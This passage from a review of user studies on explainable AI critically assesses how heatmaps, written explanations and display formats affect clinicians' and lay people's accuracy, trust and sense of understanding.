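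Ordinary heatmaps made a similarly small difference for another group of specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Only the improvement from the prediction was significant.

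### Adding more explanation to breast scans

These trials compare one kind of explanation with none. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, increased the amount of explanation in steps. Their 28 participants, about 60 per cent of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The model was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

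The clinicians first diagnosed ten images without help, then ten more after seeing the model's diagnosis. The following sets of ten added the probability of each diagnosis, then the tumour's location, and finally separate areas showing where the model was more and less certain of that location. More explanation did not consistently improve trust or accuracy.

The design makes it hard to say why. Everyone went through the steps in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden an effect. Participants gave their own diagnosis only if they disagreed with the model, so a neutral answer presumably counted as accepting its diagnosis. The location also came from a separate network that traces the tumour before the classifier sees it, so it does not explain why the classifier called the tumour malignant.

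The probabilities had a clearer effect. In a second paper on the experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) report that high confidence scores increased trust but led to overreliance and lower accuracy. With low scores, clinicians agreed with the model less often and took longer. Some of the extra time may have been due to the images themselves, because images that get low scores are often harder for people too. Some of the explanations also increased stress.

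Explanations may help people adjust their own confidence according to whether the model is right. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the model was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. When it was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. Both differences favour explanations, but the standard errors were large, so the benefit is promising but not established.

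An odd-looking heatmap may also make people reject correct advice. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case from a study with eight radiologists in which the model correctly identified a lesion as malignant, but seven of the eight thought its heatmap focused on the wrong region. Seven kept their original diagnosis of benign, and one senior radiologist changed to malignant. This was one case, chosen because it was controversial. No one saw the model's diagnosis without the heatmap, so the radiologists might have rejected it anyway.

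### Lay people and primary-care doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials to give separate results for right and wrong advice. The trial consists of two experiments, one with 623 lay people and the other with 153 primary-care doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the paper under a new title in August 2026.

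The lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or harmless. Half were melanomas, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence, and the model was right about ten of the 12 moles each person judged. One group saw nothing more, one also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, one also saw similar images with the predicted diagnosis, and one also read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early language model that accepts images.

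People were right 69.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.8 per cent with the model's help. They would have scored 83.3 per cent by copying the model. The table shows the change in accuracy for each group, in percentage points.

| Shown with the image | All moles | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
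| Also similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The first column can be calculated from the other two. For written explanations, 10/12 of 13.4 minus 2/12 of 21.1 is about 7.7. Every explanation increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice, as would happen if people copied the model more often. Similar images may have made the predicted label look plausible, as dog photographs seem to have done in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

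Heatmaps had little effect. The group that saw them gained 0.9 points more than the prediction-only group when the model was right, and lost 0.7 points more when it was wrong. Written explanations had a larger effect, and the additional harm they caused when the model was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035). The explanations seldom contained invented symptoms, but they often cited criteria such as an irregular border for moles where these were barely visible.

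The best display depends on how often the model is right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to other models, the explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. But average accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm. People improved by 11.1 points on harmless moles, which leaves a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

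People's accuracy fell more when the model was wrong than it rose when the model was right. This does not prove that they followed its advice blindly, because people who are usually right have more correct answers to lose than mistakes to correct. If their unaided accuracy was 69.7 per cent both on the moles the model got right and on those it got wrong, those who read written explanations corrected about 44 per cent of their mistakes when the model was right, and abandoned about 30 per cent of their correct answers when it was wrong. They may therefore have been somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, although the moles the model got wrong were probably harder.

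The doctors had a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, helped by a list of 445 diseases. Guessing would almost never be right. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5 per cent of the time without the model and about 33 per cent with it. The model was right about 79 per cent of the time.

The doctors gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written explanations (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268). The trial therefore does not establish Zewe's claim, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best with only a prediction.

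Wrong advice did not reduce the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weak because the doctors' accuracy was already low without the model's help. If a doctor replaced one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis, the model would have misled them without changing their accuracy. To test properly whether expertise protects doctors, researchers would need to count how often they adopted the model's mistakes, or use a task they could do well unaided.

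The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people, who did a different task. But it partly depends on counting participants as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the model was right. Someone could fit that definition without following the model. A doctor who ignored the model and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing both of two cases that the model got wrong.

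The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8 per cent alone, compared with 72.5 per cent for the others). Someone who ignores the model and is right 60 per cent of the time has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong on both cases the model gets wrong, compared with 4 per cent for someone who is right 80 per cent of the time. This measure would therefore make the people who most need help look the easiest to mislead even if they were not, although they may well be.

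### Confidence and the order of advice

Lay people's confidence rose by only 1.5 per cent with the model's help. When the model was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between their confidence and their accuracy. Among doctors, confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps (2.8 points) and written explanations (3.5 points). Doctors who read written explanations were also better at knowing when they were right, with a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model.

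In half of the conditions, participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. In the other half, they saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own, then reconsidered their answers with the model's output hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

Xu told Columbia DBMI that people became more deferential when they saw the model's recommendation first, including doctors who read written explanations. The share of deferential doctors in that condition was 19 points higher, but each of the eight conditions had only about 19 doctors, so the difference was about four people. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first is still a reasonable precaution, since it did not measurably reduce accuracy.

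### Heatmaps that radiologists prefer

Clinicians may judge a heatmap by more than how well it matches the marked regions of an image. Researchers in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four vision-language models with regions that radiologists had marked on thousands of chest X-rays, The New Indian Express reported in 2026. MAIRA-2's heatmaps matched those regions best, but two radiologists who reviewed the heatmaps rated MedGemma's higher.

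The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more useful because radiologists need to examine the area around an abnormality to see how far the disease extends. They also found that the models located disease less accurately without the diagnosis in their input. A heatmap may therefore show where a disease usually appears rather than what led the model to its diagnosis.

Other radiologists have complained of the opposite problem. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps for a muscle disease and found them "very broad and generic", with some highlighting in the wrong place. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. A wide margin around the right spot may help on a chest X-ray but fail to show which muscle matters in a scan of many. But one study had only two radiologists and the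 other seven, so personal taste could explain the difference just as well. Neither result shows whether the preferred heatmaps would lead to better diagnoses.

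## Trust, self-rated understanding and what reviews of the studies find

Like the studies of which heatmaps radiologists prefer, many papers on new explanation methods measure only opinions. Participants say whether they like an explanation, trust the model or feel they understand it, and the papers present high ratings as evidence that the method works.

### Ratings without a test

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried to get clearer heatmaps by changing how they trained the network. They compared plain gradient heatmaps from three networks: an ordinary one, one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, and one with the same adversarial training that also blurred some of its internal feature maps.

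The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated 60 heatmaps of clothing, animals and vehicles without knowing which network had produced them. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it was sufficient to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table shows their average ratings beside each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

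| Network | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy on clothing | Accuracy on animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarially trained, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the ordinary network, which was the most accurate on unaltered images. The other two networks may deserve more trust where someone might attack the system, because they were right on 54 to 68 per cent of images altered to fool them, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for the ordinary network. But the students did not know which network they were rating, so they could not have taken either kind of accuracy into account.

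Faithfulness does not explain the ratings well either. On a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, the ordinary network's heatmaps scored 0.22 for clothing and 0.20 for the other images, while the top-rated network's scored 0.23 and 0.24. The students commented mostly on appearance. They called the ordinary heatmaps noisy and liked the smoothed ones for matching the object, though matching the object is not evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

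The study supports the claim that graduate students find the smoothed heatmaps clearer. To test whether the students understood the networks better, Bhusal and colleagues would have had to ask them questions with right answers, such as what a network would output for a new image. They could also have mixed in heatmaps from the wrong image to see whether the ratings fell. The ratings for random blobs in the age-guessing study suggest that the students' ratings might not have fallen much.

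Participants' ratings have often diverged from their test results in studies that collected both. Kares and colleagues' participants were about equally satisfied with three kinds of heatmap, even though the three led to different scores. Among Baer and colleagues' participants, self-rated understanding varied less than performance. Explanations raised dermatologists' trust in a melanoma classifier but did not make them significantly more accurate.

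### Feeling of understanding before and after a test

People overrate their grasp of how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They lower their estimate of what they know when asked to explain a bicycle or a crossbow step by step. One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a device mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Someone who can say that a heatmap marks a fox's ears could easily make the same mistake and think they know how the classifier works.

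Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in 40 people supervised by video call and 107 who took part online. They used loan applications instead of images. Participants saw a table of applicants with a model's estimate of each one's risk of default. Red marked values that had raised the estimate, blue marked values that had lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger effects, so the table worked much like a heatmap.

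Participants explored the coloured table, wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its output and then learned their score. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The online group also gave a rating at the start, after seeing the estimates without colours.

| Rating given after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing estimates without colours | not asked | 4.33 |
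| Exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Learning their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so someone who guessed would get about 1.9 of the eight right on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Both did significantly better than guessing but got most of the questions wrong, and answering them did not lower participants' ratings of their own understanding. The online group's ratings fell only after they saw their scores, to below where they had been before they saw any colours.

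The final drop probably exaggerates the illusion, because the test was strict. In the six questions with five answers, each answer was a band of 20 percentage points, and choosing a neighbouring band counted as wrong. Across all the questions, participants' answers were on average 1.1 to 1.2 steps from the right one, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned somewhat more than their scores reflect. The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is also hard to interpret, because nobody took the test after seeing only the uncoloured table. The colours may have taught people something, or people may only have felt surer after more time with the table.

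In the supervised group, 48 per cent lowered the rating of their own understanding after writing an explanation, compared with 25 per cent of the online group. The supervised participants spent much longer on the task, including nearly 11 minutes on the writing alone. Asking people to explain a model before they rate their understanding may therefore give more realistic ratings, but only if they put effort into the explanation. In *HIVE*, which used images, participants' ratings also fell when they learned their scores, but by less.

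### How many papers test people at all

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" and found 253 matching papers. After reading these, they excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7 per cent of the full collection, had tested an explanation on people.

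The true share of papers with human tests is almost certainly higher. The search terms did not include the word "study", so the search would have missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study", and many papers describe their experiments only in the main text. The full collection also probably includes papers that apply an existing method to a new problem, which have less need for a human test than papers proposing a method. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested explanations with users. The two figures are compatible, since papers from leading conferences may be better than average, and in both reviews most papers had no human test.

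The human tests in these papers were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many did little more than ask people whether an explanation was explainable, or have them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. The 0.7 per cent therefore includes studies that would provide no evidence about understanding.

### What 68 heatmap studies found

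Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed studies that measured people's performance with heatmaps, such as their accuracy, speed or agreement with the model. She excluded studies that collected only ratings. Her literature search in February 2024 found 68 studies in 52 publications. In 37 studies the task was about the model, for example predicting its output. In 27 it was about the image, for example naming a bird, and four studies had both kinds of task.

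Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with a no-explanation baseline. Benefits appeared in 26 of these (55.3 per cent), null effects in 33 (70.2 per cent) and harm in 14 (29.8 per cent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could produce all three results in different conditions.

Müller warns that the percentages show only that an outcome occurred somewhere in a study, not how large or consistent it was. They therefore don't show that heatmaps work about half the time. A study with many conditions has more chances to report each outcome than a study with two. A null effect may also mean only that the groups were too small, and just over half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. Müller's breakdown by task is more informative.

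| What participants had to do | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Spot a bug or bias in a model | Mostly helped |
| Learn how a model correctly separates similar classes | Helped |
| Work out why a model misclassifies images | Did not help, and sometimes harmed |
| Classify everyday images | No convincing benefit |
| Classify difficult images, including medical ones | Rarely helped |
| Learn to classify images themselves, with heatmaps as feedback | Helped |

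Müller explains the pattern as Colin and colleagues explained their fox result, by the difference between where the evidence is and what it is. In one of the studies she reviews, experienced chess players chose better moves with a heatmap that marked the important positions. They did worse with two other kinds of heatmap, which marked too few positions or too many.

Some rows of the table depend on very few experiments. The evidence that heatmaps help people learn how a model separates similar classes comes from the leaf task of Colin and colleagues and from *CRAFT*, which reused the same task and baseline figures, so this is closer to one result than two. The evidence on biases is broader, but neither the LIME experiment nor the 2020 study of dog classifiers had a separate group without heatmaps. Heatmaps also helped in Colin and colleagues' controlled version of the husky and wolf task,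 so they probably do help people notice flaws as visible as a snowy background.

The effect of heatmaps also depended on whether the model was right. In tasks about the model, heatmaps mostly helped when the model was wrong, perhaps because they showed people that it could fail on images people found easy. In tasks about the image, heatmaps helped only when the model was right. Müller suggests that heatmaps direct people to the right features in those cases, but the same result would appear if heatmaps made people more willing to agree with the model. She cites several studies in which people followed wrong predictions more often with heatmaps, and one in which physicians diagnosed disease in normal images.

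Heatmaps did worse than extended heatmaps or other kinds of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies that made such a comparison. This count probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives. In about half of the publications, the user study served to support a new technical method, and researchers are less likely to publish a new method that performs worse than an ordinary heatmap. The review also found that heatmap quality made surprisingly little difference, but a later experiment with shifted heatmaps by Baer and colleagues found a clear effect.

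### What the viewer already knows

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a different account of the mixed results, based on what people know about the subject before they see an explanation. They define three functions for an input $x$:

$$f(x) = \text{the right answer}, \qquad g(x) = \text{the model's output}, \qquad z(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq g(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

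People try to learn $g$ when they predict the model, $f$ when they make a decision, and $z$ when they decide whether to trust the model. Researchers compute nearly all explanations from $g$ alone.

Chen and colleagues then consider someone with no relevant knowledge. If they cannot see the model's output, an explanation can help them predict it, because both come from $g$. Once they can see the output, the explanation cannot help them find the right answer or recognise a mistake, because it adds nothing about $f$ that the model has not already used. Their best policy is then to copy the model. In the paper's example, an alien who knows no human language sees that a text classifier relied on the word "basketball". The alien can learn that this string goes with the label "sports", but cannot judge whether it should.

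People who know something about the subject can use an explanation to judge whether the highlighted feature is relevant and whether it should push the answer in the direction the model took. Either judgement can be wrong if their beliefs about the subject are wrong.

Suppose an app labels 100 photographed mushrooms "edible", and 20 of them are poisonous. Its heatmaps are perfectly faithful. Some cover the gills and the base of the stem, and others cover only the white cap.

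| Heatmap covers | Edible | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Gills and base of the stem | 72 | 4 |
| White cap only | 8 | 16 |

Anna knows that some deadly mushrooms also have white caps, so she rejects the label when the heatmap covers only the cap. She accepts 76 mushrooms, of which 4 (about 5 per cent) are poisonous. Ben believes that a clean white cap means a mushroom is safe, so he does the opposite and accepts the label only when the heatmap covers the cap. He accepts 24 mushrooms, of which 16 are poisonous. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms cannot interpret the heatmaps and accepts all 100, of which 20 are poisonous.

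The proof has a gap in how it handles mistakes, because it assumes the viewer has all the information in the model, while a real user sees only one label. If heatmaps were scattered whenever the model's confidence was low, a user who knew nothing about mushrooms could treat a scattered heatmap as a warning, just like a low confidence score. The label would still be the user's best guess, but the user would know when to ask an expert. But the user would first have to learn that scattered heatmaps go with mistakes.

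Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, an invented model's prediction, and a highlight on whichever feature had supposedly mattered more. For 106 of them, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", so that participants could make little use of ordinary beliefs about income. This group agreed with the model 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who saw the real names.

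The comparison is less striking than it looks, because the researchers made half the predictions contradict what most people would expect, and people who could read the profiles were bound to reject many of those. A smaller comparison gives better evidence for the theory. It covers the 70 people who said beforehand that education mattered more than age and that income rises with both. When the model's prediction matched their expectations, they agreed with it 90.7 per cent of the time if the highlight was on education and 83.6 per cent if it was on age (p = 0.017). The kinds of profile and the predictions were the same, so the highlight probably caused the difference. But the incomes were invented and the study measured only agreement, so it cannot show that the highlights led to better decisions.

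The account fits much of Müller's table. It implies that explanations can help people predict a model's behaviour even when they know nothing about the subject, but add little when people can already see that a label is wrong, as with everyday objects. It would also explain why dermatologists with more experience of examining moles under magnification tended to gain more from a classifier's explanations. However, the theory doesn't predict whether an explanation will help in the cases where it could, and the fox heatmaps failed in one such case. Researchers could also attribute almost any result to people's intuitions afterwards, so they need to measure those intuitions before showing the explanations, as this experiment did.

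### How the display changes what people see

The way a designer displays a model explanation affects how people read it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested three ways of displaying the same Grad-CAM results. A mask shows only the regions above a chosen importance threshold, a contour plot draws lines around regions of equal importance, as on a hiking map, and a heatmap shows importance with a continuous range of colours.

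The 90 participants were split equally among the three formats. In each of 60 trials, they saw one photograph with nine versions of the same map, which differed only in settings such as the threshold. They picked every version that they thought captured the object well, and could pick none. The researchers measured the actual fit as the overlap between the map's important region $S$ and the object's outline $G$:

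$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. For every 0.1 increase in the score, people accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heatmaps or contour plots, but about 0.4 more of the nine masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks made from the same data. The heatmap's darker areas apparently let people discount weakly highlighted patches, whereas a mask gives every patch the same weight.

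The thresholds may explain part of this difference. The nine masks covered the whole range. Low thresholds leave most of the photograph visible and high ones leave almost nothing, so some masks were bound to look wrong. The effect of the threshold still matters, because anyone who publishes a heatmap has to choose one and can make the same result look more or less convincing.

Participants were also more forgiving of maps that spilled over the edges of the object than of maps that covered only part of it, and they preferred maps with a sharp division between important and unimportant areas. These preferences could mislead them about the model. If a classifier recognises a dog by its ears, the map should highlight only the ears, and people would tend to rate that map lower. Zhao and colleagues also made a map for each of the network's five most likely labels, so a map could fit the object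 perfectly while explaining a wrong label.

There is less evidence that format changes how well people perform. In one study that Müller reviews, experienced radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists benefited instead from ordinary heatmap colours rather than a scheme that used red and blue to mean "fracture" and "no fracture". Another study found no difference between colouring a photograph and blurring its unimportant parts.

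*SketchXplain* changes the format more radically, using line drawings to show what is in the important region as well as where it is. Participants chose an expression and named the muscle movements in the face, such as a raised lip corner. Except at the shortest exposure, they recalled more of these movements from the sketches than from heatmaps, even when the heatmap lay over the photograph. For the mouth and nose, they also recalled more from the sketches than from plain outlines. Fewer than two in five of the 466 people recruited passed the screening, which included a test of reading the pictures, so the sketches may be harder for people in general to read.

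The researchers also interviewed ten lay people who looked at explanations of skin lesions. One participant saw a photograph in which a grey mask dimmed the unimportant areas, and mistook the mask for uneven colour in the lesion, a warning sign of melanoma. Participants found that the sketches showed irregular borders more clearly, but some said the extra lines took longer to understand. The interviews did not measure whether anyone's diagnoses improved.

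The program's sketches of faces could also make the classifier's mistakes more convincing. The program adjusts the strokes to resemble the photograph, but for most of the process it also adjusts them to match the classifier's predicted label. If the classifier mistakes a surprised face for a happy one, the program will tend to favour strokes that look happy. The researchers did not test whether people could detect the classifier's errors from the sketches.
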